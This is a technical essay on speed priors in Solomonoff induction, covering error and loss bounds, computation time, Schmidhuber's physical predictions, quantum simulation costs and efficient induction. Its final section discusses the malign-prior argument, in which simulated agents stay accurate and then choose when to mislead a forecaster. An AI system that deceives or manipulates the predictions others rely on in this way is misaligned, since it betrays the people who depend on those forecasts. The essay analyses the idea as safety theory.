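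The polynomial g depends on the source. The theorem covers a source that takes n^50 steps, but the penalty for that source is 50·log2(n) bits, or about 1,000 bits after a million digits. The theorem also doesn't bound the constants, which include the length of the source's description.

### What S_Fast does with random data

The proof fails for S_Fast because the input bits that supply the randomness are part of the program, and S_Fast counts a program's length twice. Keeping the shortest input now gives a lower bound of μ(x)^2 divided by a polynomial. The resulting bound on the extra logarithmic loss includes the entropy of the data, which can grow in proportion to n. For the source with one unpredictable digit in ten, the entropy of a million digits is about 469,000 bits. Hutter's formula then permits about a million extra errors in a million forecasts, so it guarantees nothing.

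A sharper estimate of the same quantity would not help. Up to a constant factor, each term in S_Fast(x) is at most the square of the corresponding term 2^(-|p|) in M(x). The sum of the squares of positive numbers never exceeds the square of their sum, so S_Fast(x) is at most a constant times M(x)^2. A typical string of a million fair coin tosses has a probability of about 2^(-1,000,000) under M, so it has at most about 2^(-2,000,000) under S_Fast. The logarithmic loss of S_Fast is about two million bits, twice the loss of someone who knows that the coin is fair.

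This doesn't prove that S_Fast predicts the wrong digits, because S_Fast is a semimeasure and much of the missing probability may have been lost without favouring either continuation. If the squaring carried over to single digits, which the inequality doesn't establish, a source with odds of 9 to 1 for a 0 would get odds of 81 to 1. Those odds would still identify the likelier digit, but anyone who used them to place bets would be badly overconfident.

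Filan and colleagues left all the predictive properties of S_Fast open in their conference abstract. In the longer version, they settle the case without randomness but not the random case, where they suspect that the S_Kt result does not hold. No later paper appears to have settled the random case.

### When the source needs exponential time

For any positive constant c, a program that takes 2^(cn) steps to print n digits has a time penalty of cn bits. The penalty grows in proportion to the length of the data, so the polynomial in the theorem no longer applies. Whether the program can still outweigh faster ones depends on how many bits it saves by predicting the data better than they do.

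A lookup table is always available as a rival hypothesis, and its total cost for n digits is at most n + log2(n) bits plus a constant, as *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) notes. After 1,000 digits, a 100-bit program with c = 0.5 has a total cost of 600 bits, against about 1,010 for the table. With c = 1.5, the program's total cost is 1,600 bits, and the table's advantage grows with every further digit.

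Under S_Kt, a fast program that predicts imperfectly can outweigh a slow one that predicts every digit correctly. Suppose the fast program has an average logarithmic loss of 0.3 bits per digit, and the slow program takes exponential time, which adds a penalty of c bits per digit. After 1,000 digits the slow program has saved 300 bits. If c = 0.5, its time penalty is 500 bits, so the fast program is ahead by 200 bits, apart from any difference in length. If c = 0.1, the penalty is only 100 bits, and the slow program is ahead by 200. In the long run, an exponential-time program outweighs a fast one under S_Kt only if it saves more than c bits per digit. Under M, the perfect program would eventually outweigh the imperfect one for any c.

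Under S_Fast the saving counts twice, because the fast program needs extra input bits to account for its errors, and S_Fast doubles the penalty for input bits. With c = 0.5, the slow program saves 600 bits against a time penalty of 500, so it is favoured. The threshold also depends on the machine. If another machine squares all running times, 2^(cn) becomes 2^(2cn), and the required saving doubles. This comparison also matters for physics, because the known general methods for simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer take exponential time.

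The guarantee weakens gradually as programs get slower. At one bit per error, S_Kt makes at most |p| + cn errors on a sequence that p prints in 2^(cn) steps. For a 100-bit program with c = 0.01, that is 10,100 errors in a million digits, or about one per cent. With c = 0.5 the bound is 500,100, no better than guessing. The bound is lower for running times between polynomial and exponential. A program that takes 2^(√n) steps incurs a 1,000-bit penalty at a million digits, so S_Kt makes at most 1,100 errors, and the proportion of errors tends to zero as n grows.

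### The time needed to compute a speed prior

Both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy, unlike M. Filan and colleagues compute S_Fast(x) by running the phases of FAST, which gives each program a share of the time according to its length, and adding up the contributions of programs that print x. After k phases, the remaining contributions total at most 2^(-k), so the computation can stop once this bound is small compared with the sum so far.

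In the worst case, x has no pattern and S_Fast(x) is about 2^(-2n), up to a polynomial factor. The computation then needs about 2n phases, and the first k phases take about k·2^(k+1) steps, so the time grows exponentially with the length of the data. Twenty digits take around 40 phases and 10^14 steps, and 100 digits take more than 10^60 steps.

Computing S_Kt by the same method takes far longer, because long programs contribute more to it. S_Fast gives them little weight, since it counts their length twice. Under S_Kt, each program longer than k bits contributes little, but there can be very many of them. Filan and colleagues show that their total contribution is at most about 1/k, because a machine needs more than k steps to read more than k bits. The remainder after k phases is therefore at most about 2/k, compared with 2^(-k) for S_Fast. The time is doubly exponential in the length of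 the data. For 20 patternless digits, the method needs about two million phases, and so more than 2^2,000,000 steps.

Computing S_Fast takes fewer steps when the data have a simple cause. If a program p prints the sequence in polynomial time f(n), then S_Fast(x) is at least 2^(-2|p|)/f(n), and the sum soon becomes large enough for the computation to stop. Computing S_Fast for the observed digits then takes on the order of f(n)·log(n) steps.

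A forecast also requires the probability of a continuation that may never occur. Filan and colleagues bound this probability with a program that runs p for n digits and then prints a chosen digit. Writing down n takes about 2·log2(n) bits, which S_Fast counts twice, so the bound falls by a factor of about n^4. Forecasting still takes polynomial time, but the same approach for S_Kt takes exponential time even on these easy sequences.

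The number of steps needed to compute S_Fast is polynomial in n, but it also includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), which is about 10^60 for a 100-bit program. If that program runs for n^2 steps and the data is a million digits long, computing S_Fast(x) would take roughly 10^75 steps. S_Fast is computable in a much stronger sense than M, but this method is no closer to practical use unless the program behind the data is very short.

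These running times are upper limits from one method, and faster methods may exist. Filan and colleagues leave open how much faster, but they prove that neither speed prior can be computed in polynomial time.

### A sequence that always contradicts the predictor

Their proof uses the same kind of contrary sequence as the argument that M is uncomputable. Let A be any program that computes an approximation to S_Kt. Suppose a predictor guesses whichever digit A gives a higher probability, or 0 if there is a tie. Each digit of the sequence is the opposite of that guess, so the predictor gets every digit wrong.

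M does much better on this sequence. The construction and A together form a single program of perhaps 1,000 bits, so M's total loss on the sequence is at most 1,000 bits. M loses at least one bit on each error, so it makes at most 1,000 errors, while A gets every digit wrong.

The loss bound for S_Kt doesn't apply here, because the sequence is too slow to compute. With the method described above, A takes a doubly exponential number of steps, so the time penalty, which is the logarithm of that number, grows exponentially. After 20 digits the penalty is about two million bits, while a program that simply lists those digits needs little more than 20 bits. This is the clearest case in which Solomonoff's results no longer hold. It matters little in practice for S_Kt, though, because even the tenth digit would take about 2^2,000 steps, so nobody could ever produce much of the sequence.

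Suppose that A ran in polynomial time. Printing n digits of the contrary sequence takes n runs of A, so the sequence would also be computable in polynomial time. By the loss bound, a predictor based on a close approximation to S_Kt makes only on the order of log(n) errors on any such sequence. But this predictor makes n errors on the first n digits of the contrary sequence, so no polynomial-time program can approximate S_Kt closely. The same reasoning works for S_Fast, because the contrary sequence is deterministic and the bound for S_Fast covers it.

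The argument depends on S_Kt being a good predictor and doesn't extend to the Levin complexity Kt(x), although the two have similar definitions. Whether Kt is computable in polynomial time is a longstanding open problem, according to Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*.

More generally, a predictor that learns every sequence in a class cannot belong to that class if the class is closed under this construction. If the predictor were in the class, the sequence that contradicts it would be too, and the predictor would fail on that sequence. The classes of computable methods and polynomial-time methods are both closed in this way. The class of methods that take at most n^2 steps may not be, because running such a method again for each digit can take about n^3 steps in total.

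Legg applies the same construction to the length of predictors in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* The contrary sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor, so a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of about n. Some predictor of roughly that complexity does learn them all. Legg notes that the impossibility result also holds for complexity measures that include computation time, since reversing a digit takes hardly any time. Changing the penalty therefore changes which sequences a predictor fails to learn, but every computable predictor still fails on some sequence.

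### How much extra time is necessary

The contrary sequence shows only that a predictor must exceed the limits of the class it learns, and the excess can be small. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) includes a result about strategies for betting on successive digits. For any polynomial time limit t(n), a single strategy running in t(n)·n·log(n) steps always wins at least a fixed fraction of what any strategy within the limit wins. With t(n) = n^2 and 1,000 digits, that strategy takes about 10^10 steps, compared with a limit of 10^6 for the others.

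The same construction should also work with a limit such as n^(log2 n), which eventually exceeds every polynomial. One strategy would then match all polynomial-time strategies in far less than exponential time. So learning every polynomial-time source in the long run does not require the doubly exponential time that S_Kt takes. But because the fixed fraction can be extremely small, the strategy may need an enormous amount of data before it matches a rival whose program has a few hundred bits. S_Kt matches the same rival after a number of errors roughly equal to the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time.

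Learning quickly from a reasonable amount of data is harder, and cryptography limits what is possible. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) recalls an earlier result that universal extrapolation, which means continuing data from any efficient source, is infeasible if and only if one-way functions exist. If they do exist, as cryptographers believe, no efficient predictor can match S_Kt on short data from every efficient source.

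*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* shows that if an efficient algorithm could estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, a randomised polynomial-time predictor could learn any source with an s-bit description and a known time limit. Conditioning on all the past data at once can take time exponential in s, so the predictor divides the data into large blocks. It gives the earlier blocks to the candidate programs as auxiliary input and conditions only on the part of the current block it has already seen.

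Both the predictor and M need on the order of s/(ε^2·δ) observations to forecast within ε of the true probabilities on all but a small constant fraction δ of positions. With s = 100 and both ε and δ equal to 0.1, that is about 100,000 observations, ignoring constants. The time limit thus adds little to the data required, and computation is the obstacle to fast learning. The predictor also relies on an assumption that implies certain one-way functions do not exist, so most cryptographers would expect the assumption to be false.

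## How a time penalty changes the odds of physical theories

Quantum mechanics is a hard case for speed priors because it is one of the best-confirmed theories in science but is slow to compute. Every known general method for simulating it on an ordinary computer takes time that grows exponentially with the number of particles, so the polynomial-time learning guarantee for S_Kt may not apply to the physical world. Schmidhuber instead assumed that our universe's history is a sample from the speed prior, and derived predictions that disagree with mainstream physics.

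### A universe drawn from the speed prior

In Schmidhuber's picture, a program computes each state of the universe from the previous state and some noise. He predicts that a short, fast pseudorandom program generates this noise, whereas on the usual view it is truly random. For example, on the usual view nothing determines when a particular neutron will undergo beta decay, which turns it into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Schmidhuber predicts that the pseudorandom program fixes these moments, so the decays of widely separated neutrons may follow a common pattern. He expects the same of measurements on entangled particles, whose joint state does not split into a separate state for each particle.

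The prediction follows from the sampling procedure GUESS, which halves its time budget for every input bit. A universe that uses a million truly random bits therefore needs an initial budget of at least 2^1,000,000 steps, which has a probability of about 2^(-1,000,000). A pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed can compute a million bits from only the seed and its own code.

The prediction depends on S_Fast counting length twice. Under S_Kt, a million random bits multiply a history's weight by 2^(-1,000,000), but there are 2^1,000,000 such histories, so these factors sum to 1. Adding a pseudorandom generator makes the program longer and no faster, so S_Kt gives truly random histories more total weight than pseudorandom ones. Under S_Fast, the factor for each history is 2^(-2,000,000), so the sum is only 2^(-1,000,000). Someone who prefers S_Kt because it learns better from random data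 therefore has no reason to look for a hidden program behind beta decay.

Schmidhuber's second prediction is that the universe is unlikely to last many times longer than it already has, because probability halves with each phase of FAST. If the universe takes about equally long to compute at every stage, the probability that its history will become 2^n times longer than it is now is at most 2^(-n). The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so its chance of reaching 14 trillion years would be at most about one in a thousand. He allows for an exception if the early states are much harder to compute than the later ones.

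This second prediction comes entirely from the probability that a speed prior loses with each digit, so rescaling the forecasts for the next digit to add up to one removes it. It is also close to untestable, as he concedes. When the universe was one hundredth of its present age, a believer would have given it at most a one in a hundred chance of lasting until now, but one failed prediction at those odds is only weak evidence against the prior.

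In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he made a third prediction, that large-scale quantum computers, such as those that would break cryptographic codes, will not work well because they would require too many computational resources. He makes an exception for machines that simulate quantum systems. This exception is hard to reconcile with his reasoning, because the known general methods for simulating a strongly entangled system on an ordinary computer take exponentially many steps, whether the system is a code-breaking machine or a piece of matter.

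### Bell tests and hidden programs

No experiment has revealed a pseudorandom program behind quantum noise. In 2000 Schmidhuber suggested that perhaps nobody had looked systematically. He added that a search could miss an existing program because its output may look random, as the digits of π do, and because the data may have gaps. The pattern in the numbers from 1 to 100 is obvious, for example, but much harder to see if only 7, 19, 54 and 57 remain. Finding a pattern would confirm the prediction, but a failed search would rule out only simple generators.

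Bell tests provide stronger constraints. In a common version, two distant people, Alice and Bob, each choose a setting, 0 or 1, and measure a particle, getting a result of 0 or 1. A round succeeds if their results agree, except when both settings are 1, when they must differ. If each result depends only on the local setting and on what the particles carried from their common source, the success rate cannot exceed 75 per cent. Quantum mechanics allows about 85 per cent. Three experiments published in 2015 made it almost certain that nature exceeds the limits on such local explanations, according to *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (Bendersky, Senno and colleagues, 2016).

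A deterministic program can do so only if a result on one side depends on the setting on the other. Schmidhuber allowed for this by describing the hidden patterns as possibly nonlocal. But Bendersky and colleagues prove that the dependence cannot stay hidden if the mechanism is computable and Alice and Bob know an upper limit on its running time.

The proof describes a way for Alice to send Bob a message using two kinds of rounds. In learning rounds, they use settings they agreed on in advance, and Bob searches a list for the first program that reproduces all his results so far. In signalling rounds, Alice's setting encodes a bit of her message, and Bob uses his current program to choose a setting at which his result will reveal which setting she used. They also agree in advance on the order of the two kinds of rounds, which is too hard for the mechanism to predict within its time limit.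 After finitely many rounds, Bob's program makes no more mistakes, and he can read the message. If he and Alice are far enough apart, the message reaches him faster than light could.

The assumption of a time limit suits the speed prior, because the hidden program is supposed to be fast. Nobody has observed a signal faster than light, so the theorem is evidence against Schmidhuber's first prediction. It doesn't refute the prediction, because the proof gives no advance limit on the number of rounds. If the generator has a 256-bit seed, Bob may have to discard up to about 2^256 wrong candidates before finding the right one. But a generator that well hidden would conflict with Schmidhuber's suggestion that it might not be very hard to find.

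The prediction can also hold if a single program computes the experimenters as well as the particles. That program also computes the prearranged sequence, so the sequence is no longer too hard for it, and it can coordinate the settings with the results. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) proves a related theorem, that if the settings are incompressible and independent, and no signals pass, the results must be uncomputable. The theorem doesn't apply in a fully computed universe, because the settings there are compressible. But experimenters in such a universe could never choose settings independently of the particles they measure, and most experiments rely on such choices.

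### What quantum mechanics costs in bits

A Bell test takes little computation to simulate because it involves only two particles. Simulating many entangled particles takes more computation. N particles with two possible states each, called qubits, have 2^N joint configurations, and quantum mechanics assigns each configuration a complex number called an amplitude. Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, compare this description to a process driven by coin tosses, with amplitudes in place of probabilities. The squared magnitudes of the amplitudes add up to one, as probabilities do.

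A program can simulate a classical random process by choosing at random at each branch and following only one path. This doesn't work for quantum mechanics, because amplitudes can cancel each other, so the probability of one outcome depends on many paths. The direct method stores all 2^N amplitudes of an N-qubit system and updates them at every operation, which takes about G·2^N steps for G operations. A speed prior converts this into a penalty of N + log2(G) bits, which is about 60 bits for 50 qubits and 1,000 operations.

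Data from the experiment can offset the time penalty. In random circuit sampling, experimenters apply a random sequence of operations and record the qubits' final states as a string of zeros and ones. An ideal circuit makes some strings more likely than others. A theory that computes these probabilities gains about 0.6 bits per run over a theory that treats all strings as equally likely, so about 100 runs offset the 60-bit penalty. A noisy machine needs more runs because its strings are closer to uniformly random.

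A person can still check this calculation at about that size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *2^n is exponential, but 2^50 is finite*, gives around 50 qubits as the target for such experiments because an ordinary computer can still simulate the circuit, though this takes far more computation than running it on a quantum computer. With 70 qubits, no existing computer has enough memory for all the amplitudes. The data may still outweigh the time penalty under S_Kt, but nobody can calculate by how much using the direct method.

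The observable universe, by contrast, contains roughly 10^80 particles. A program that tracks the amplitudes of all their joint configurations takes at least about 2^(10^80) steps, so its time penalty is about 10^80 bits. All the data ever recorded amount to well under 10^30 bits, and no theory can shorten the description of the data by more bits than the data contain. Under either speed prior, a universal wave function computed in this way therefore has less weight than a lookup table of every observation.

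One reply uses the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the wave function. The 2^N steps would then also produce an enormous number of observers, and the computation per observer might be no greater than in a simpler world. But S_Fast and S_Kt divide a program's weight by its total running time, however many observers it contains, so the reply requires a different prior.

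### Theories that compute less

Under a time penalty, the universal wave function loses probability mainly to programs that calculate less of the world but predict almost the same observations. One such program might apply exact quantum mechanics to isolated laboratory systems and use approximations everywhere else. Another might compute only what observers see, representing a distant star as a point of light until somebody aims a telescope at it.

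These programs need extra code to decide what to calculate and how precisely. In a world without quantum mechanics, the time they save reduces their penalty under a speed prior only slightly. Suppose a full simulation takes 10^120 steps, a penalty of about 400 bits, and a simulation of the Earth with a simplified picture of the sky takes 10^60, a penalty of about 200 bits. If the extra code is 500 bits long, the full simulation is still favoured by 300 bits under S_Kt and by about 800 under S_Fast. In a quantum world, the same 500 bits of code could reduce the penalty by nearly 10^80 bits. Because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, it is too small to favour a world that exists only where people look, unless the full world takes exponential time to simulate.

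The programs that gain probability under a time penalty must still match the experiments. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) notes that electrons, whose behaviour underlies chemistry and materials science, can be hard to simulate in more than one dimension, particularly if they are strongly entangled. A piece of metal contains an enormous number of electrons, but observers usually measure only a few of its bulk properties to limited precision, and an approximation may be good enough to match those measurements.

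All this assumes that no fast classical simulation of quantum mechanics exists, which nobody has proved. If an ordinary computer could simulate N particles in N^3 steps, the time penalty for 10^80 particles would fall from 10^80 bits to about 800. A theory that leaves things out to reduce computation would then have little advantage.

Alternatively, quantum mechanics may be wrong, and something simpler may lie behind it. In *Collaborative Refutation*, Aaronson considers a simple classical model that everyone has overlooked since the 1920s about as probable as a Moon made of Gruyère. A speed prior that counts ordinary steps would give such a model an advantage of up to 10^80 bits over the universal wave function. His judgement therefore conflicts sharply with the prior, unless the model already fails to fit the data.

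Aaronson makes a related point in the comments on another post, *So You Think Quantum Computing Is Bunk?* A reader had proposed that superpositions, the states that combine several configurations, last only for tiny intervals, so quantum computers would give no exponential speed-up. Aaronson replies that if the theory retains all the usual interference effects, it also permits quantum computing, which relies on the same effects in a large number of particles. A theory that takes little computing time on an ordinary machine must therefore either contain a fast classical simulation of quantum mechanics or depart from quantum mechanics in some experiment.

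### Where a speed prior expects quantum computers to fail

The penalty depends on the logarithm of a program's total running time, which is determined mostly by the longest part of the computation. If simulating the rest of the world already takes 2^400 steps, a quantum computing experiment that takes 2^81 more adds practically nothing to the penalty. The penalty grows noticeably only when the quantum computer becomes harder to simulate than everything else, at nearly 400 qubits in this example. The threshold is lower for a program that computes less of the world.

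Two hypothetical programs each spend 2^400 steps on the rest of the world. The first applies exact quantum mechanics to every isolated system. The second does the same for systems of up to 400 qubits but prints noise for anything larger, which adds 20 bits to its length. For an experiment with 410 qubits, the first program's time penalty rises by about 10 bits, and S_Kt still favours it by about a thousand to one. With 430 qubits the penalty rises by 30 bits, and S_Kt favours the second program by about a thousand to one. Under S_Fast the 20 bits of extra length count double, so the odds become even at 440 qubits instead of 420. M would favour the first program by about a million to one for an experiment of any size.

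If the 430-qubit experiment succeeds anyway, its data soon refute the second program. But a third program with a limit of 430 qubits replaces it, and the prior again predicts failure a few dozen qubits further on.

Experiments have not yet reached this range. IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had run a circuit on 70 logical qubits, each encoded in several physical qubits so that errors can be detected. The circuit used 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 operations called T gates, and took about 15 minutes. IBM claims that leading classical methods would take infeasibly long, and that the experiment sets a statistical lower limit on the accuracy of the result. Simulating a circuit of this size by the direct method carries a penalty of about 81 bits. That would be a large penalty for a program that predicts only the laboratory's data, but simulating the circuit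 would barely increase the penalty on a program that simulates the world around the laboratory.

Theories that are fast to compute could also match a quantum computer's output if the machine is noisy enough. If errors accumulate as a machine grows, its output approaches pure chance, which a fast program can imitate. Experiments in error correction test whether this has to happen. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* reports that Helios, a 98-qubit machine built by Quantinuum, had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking, compared with 772 for Google's Willow chip. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) adds that errors fell about twelvefold when a logical qubit grew from 7 to 19 physical qubits, and about twelvefold again at 37. Larger encodings were thus more reliable, contrary to what a theory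 with unavoidable growing noise would suggest.

The Helios result concerns stored information, and calculation is harder. The Vanguard USA reports about seven errors per 100,000 uses of a simple operation between two logical qubits, roughly ten times the rate for storage. One physicist estimated that known useful applications would need roughly 100 logical qubits. So Schmidhuber's prediction about large-scale machines has not failed yet, but it has lost some support because error correction now works in the way large machines require.

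Breaking a code would also be a weaker test than it appears. A program that simulates the whole world has already computed the secret primes, because it simulated the computer that multiplied them. With some extra code to recognise the situation, it could copy the answer from memory without simulating the quantum computer. Sampling from a random circuit avoids this problem because the program has no answer already in memory.

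### Restricting the prior to efficient worlds

The extended Church-Turing thesis is the idea that ordinary computers can simulate physics efficiently. The original Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable at all, with no limit on how long it takes. The extended version, as Catt and Hutter give it, adds that a Turing machine with access to random bits can efficiently simulate any realistic kind of computer. They note that working quantum computers may disprove the extended version.

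In *Efficient Induction*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a prior based on the extended Church–Turing thesis, as Solomonoff's is based on the original. He starts from the idea that a prior over computable worlds seems natural because, after long observation, the universe appears computable. It also appears efficiently computable. Physics seems to be local, with each place directly affected only by its surroundings, so a logical circuit about as large as the universe's state should be able to compute the next state.

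His first version describes a world by an initial state of N bits and a circuit that turns each state into the next state and an observation. Longer descriptions have lower prior probability, and the description is as large as the universe, so no realistic amount of data could make a large universe credible. In the second version, one short program prints the initial state and another prints the circuit, for instance by repeating a simple rule at every point in space. A large universe can now have a short description and therefore a much higher prior probability, but the prior does not penalise the computation needed to simulate it.

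To account for computation again, he considers a strict limit on the size of the circuit relative to the universe, but rejects it in favour of a gradual penalty. The simplest penalty he proposes is the logarithm of running time. He thinks this treats known physical theories well. Doubling the size of the universe adds one bit to the penalty, and so does doubling the number of points in the grid that represents space.

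This is the same rate as in S_Kt, yet in the comments Christiano calls the speed prior much worse than his own approach, and another commenter considers it falsified by the enormous amount of computation physics requires. The difference comes from the machine, not the logarithm. Christiano acknowledges that the extended thesis is almost certainly false for ordinary circuits because the world is quantum, so he uses quantum circuits instead. "Falsified" is also too strong for the ordinary speed prior, since the programs that approximate most of the world avoid the exponential penalty and fit the existing data.

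### Counting steps on a quantum machine

A quantum circuit operates on amplitudes directly, so it can simulate a local quantum system in a number of steps roughly proportional to the system's size and duration. The time penalty for N particles now grows with log N rather than N.

| System | Charge on an ordinary machine | Charge on a quantum machine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 qubits, 1,000 operations | 60 bits | 10 bits |
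| 70 qubits, 2,883 operations | 81 bits | 11 bits |
| 10^80 particles, 10^120 operations | about 10^80 bits | about 400 bits |

These figures use the direct method on the ordinary machine and ignore constant factors. In the last row, a theory that computes only the observed part of the world can now save at most 400 bits, and the code that decides what to observe may need that many. The universal wave function is therefore a viable hypothesis again. We can also learn it in the usual way if we give each program p the weight 2^(-|p|)/t and multiply this by the probability that the quantum machine running p prints the data.

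Catt and Hutter instead look for quantum algorithms that calculate the speed prior faster. They leave the prior itself as it is, with time counted in ordinary steps, so the odds between physical theories don't change. One algorithm gives a quadratic speed-up, and another gives an exponential one with a cruder approximation. With both, the error can exceed the result when the probability is very small, unless one repeats the calculation many times.

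Changing the machine that counts the steps alters those odds, but someone who does this may be adjusting the penalty to fit the evidence. Nobody proposed quantum circuits as the standard of simplicity before physicists discovered quantum mechanics. The Solomonoff prior M didn't need this adjustment, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, however slowly, and so switching to a quantum reference machine changes M by at most a constant factor.

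*Efficient Induction* argues that the move to quantum circuits is much less arbitrary than it seems. The best defence of the move is that the restriction to efficient worlds was always an empirical claim, which people should revise when the evidence changes. A commenter gives a precedent from the theory of computation, where it once seemed that all computable functions might be primitive recursive, meaning roughly that a program can compute them using only loops whose length is set before they start. Then mathematicians found exceptions such as the Ackermann function, and anyone with a prior over primitive recursive functions would have had to widen it.

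We could avoid choosing a machine in hindsight by dividing the prior between machines in advance, but only if someone had already thought of the quantum machine. Equal shares for an ordinary and a quantum machine would halve the prior weight of hypotheses on each, a penalty of only one bit, and we could then use the data to choose between them. If we instead include every possible machine, weighted by the length of its description, the time penalty almost disappears. For any program p, however slow, some machine has a built-in instruction that prints the next digit of p's output in a single step. Describing this machine takes only a fixed number of bits more than describing p. The mixture therefore gives n digits of p's output a probability of at least about 2^(-|p|)/n, whatever p's running time on a realistic machine.

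So a speed prior needs a restricted list of machines, and physics is the obvious source for it. Counting quantum steps answers the objection that a time penalty penalises quantum mechanics too heavily. But the penalty can then no longer serve as independent evidence about the physics that determined the list, and Schmidhuber's argument against large quantum computers no longer works. The original difficulty would return if a later theory took exponential time even on a quantum machine. Christiano suspects that no further change of machine will be necessary, but says he does not know.

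## Whether a time penalty removes hypotheses that contain reasoning agents

Some of the programs that contribute to M describe whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent life. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the inhabitants could work out that people elsewhere use M to make forecasts, and could then influence those forecasts by controlling their own universe's output. A prior with this weakness is called "malign". A speed prior penalises these programs because they take an enormous number of steps, but whether the penalty is large enough to prevent the problem depends on how much shorter they are than a direct description of the data.

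### How a simulated universe could influence a forecast

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length. Suppose someone uses M to predict what a particular person will type. One program simulates our universe from the beginning and prints that person's keystrokes. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and prints the keystrokes they predict. The second program has more weight under M if it is shorter, even though it seems far less direct.

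A universe with simple laws takes few bits to describe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. He estimates that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to print one cell at regular intervals might together take 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, because Xu gives no example of one that leads to intelligent life.

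Once the inhabitants understand their physics, they notice that their universe has a short description. They infer that whatever happens at the places that are easiest to describe contributes to M, so they take control of some of those places. They also work out where people use M to make important decisions, and display accurate forecasts of those people's data in the places they control, so the program keeps matching the data. At a moment that matters to the inhabitants, they display something else, and M's forecast shifts. The program's code doesn't contain this plan, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length.

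### Where the program saves bits

A program has to specify a universe and then find the data in it. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws and starting state of our universe take 1,000 bits to specify, and that a rule that picks out one instrument on one planet and turns its readings into digits takes another 300. The direct program is then 1,300 bits long.

Suppose the inhabited universe also takes 1,000 bits to specify, and a rule for printing some simple part of it takes 40. The inhabitants don't know which forecast their program will be tested on, so they pick one at random from 2^60 important ones, which adds 60 bits. Their program is then 1,100 bits long, and the odds under M are 2^200 to 1 in its favour.

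The inhabitants save bits by considering only places where someone uses M for an important decision. The direct program has to distinguish the instrument from everything else in the universe, including dust clouds and the insides of stars. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of M that suits a given civilisation, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other universes and decisions would save 30 to 40 bits.

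A direct program could include the same restriction, but its code would have to define M and what counts as an important decision. Christiano thinks this would take more bits than specifying a simple universe in which life evolves and works out both. His critics disagree, and nobody has calculated either bit count.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a version of the argument by Wei Dai in which the simulators' universe and ours have the same laws and differ only in their starting states. The simulators run a trillion simulations of our planet, and Dai claims that these far outweigh the real one. But singling out one of a trillion similar copies takes about 40 bits, which multiplies each copy's weight by about 2^(-40). The trillion copies therefore have about the same total weight as a single copy that needs no singling out. A commenter on Wyeth's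 post also denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies the weight by a trillion.

According to Wyeth, the argument also requires that the other universe be simple and that intelligence evolve there without being written into the program. It must evolve early enough that the output rule doesn't need a long description of the date. The inhabitants need a great deal of computing power, must care about universes they can never visit, and may have to coordinate with rival civilisations. Christiano points out that a plan adopted by only one civilisation in a thousand adds just 10 bits to the description length. This addresses doubts about the inhabitants' motives, but their universe may still lack the computing power.

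### Doubts about the original argument

The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't observe which part of it the program prints, and many simple output rules start printing at the first moment, long before any inhabitants exist. According to Xu, Christiano replies that direct programs have a similar problem, because most simple ways of reading digits from our universe don't print anyone's typing. The program that simulates the inhabited universe only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

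The loss bound for M also limits how often such programs can mislead it. If the 1,300-bit program is the true source, M's total logarithmic loss is at most 1,300 bits. M loses about 200 bits each time programs with 2^200 times the true program's weight all predict the wrong digit, so this can happen at most six times. Wyeth adds that a program has to specify when the inhabitants intervene, and only about two million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. Interventions should therefore become rarer as the data grow, though he thinks the risk could last for many years.

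A few errors may be enough, however. A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that an internal forecaster can stay well within any such bound by predicting accurately almost all the time and choosing when to be wrong. The bound also assumes a computable source, and the source may not be computable if people act on M's forecasts and their actions affect later data.

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem can arise without the Solomonoff prior. A forecaster might reason that simulations of important decisions are far more common than real ones, conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and predict whatever the simulators want it to predict. Matolcsi proposes weighing each possibility by how much the decision would affect, which is usually far more in a real universe than in a small simulation. A time penalty would not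 correct what Matolcsi sees as the main mistake, which is basing decisions on probabilities alone.

The blogger nostalgebraist rejects the argument more directly in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). M is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can run it or simulate someone who does. The inhabitants therefore can't predict how people will use M, even though they can affect it. They can simulate people who use a computable substitute, but a practical substitute would be something like a speed prior, which favours fast programs. A program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is slow, so it would have little influence on such a prior.

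A commenter replies that influence doesn't require an exact simulation, since an expert adviser can guess what will impress a government without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist answers that an approximation may behave completely differently from the ideal when a system contains a model of itself. He is right that nobody has shown that approximate reasoning is good enough. But the claim that slow universes can't affect a practical prior depends on the size of the penalty. A strict time limit excludes them, while a logarithmic penalty may leave them with most of the weight.

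### What a civilisation costs in bits

Xu discusses the speed prior as a possible remedy. Life in a universe has to evolve, gain control of its surroundings, discover the laws of physics and simulate other universes before it can forecast anything, whereas a program that works directly on the data skips these steps. He concludes that a time penalty might reduce the weight of inhabited universes, but that one with very fast inhabitants could still dominate.

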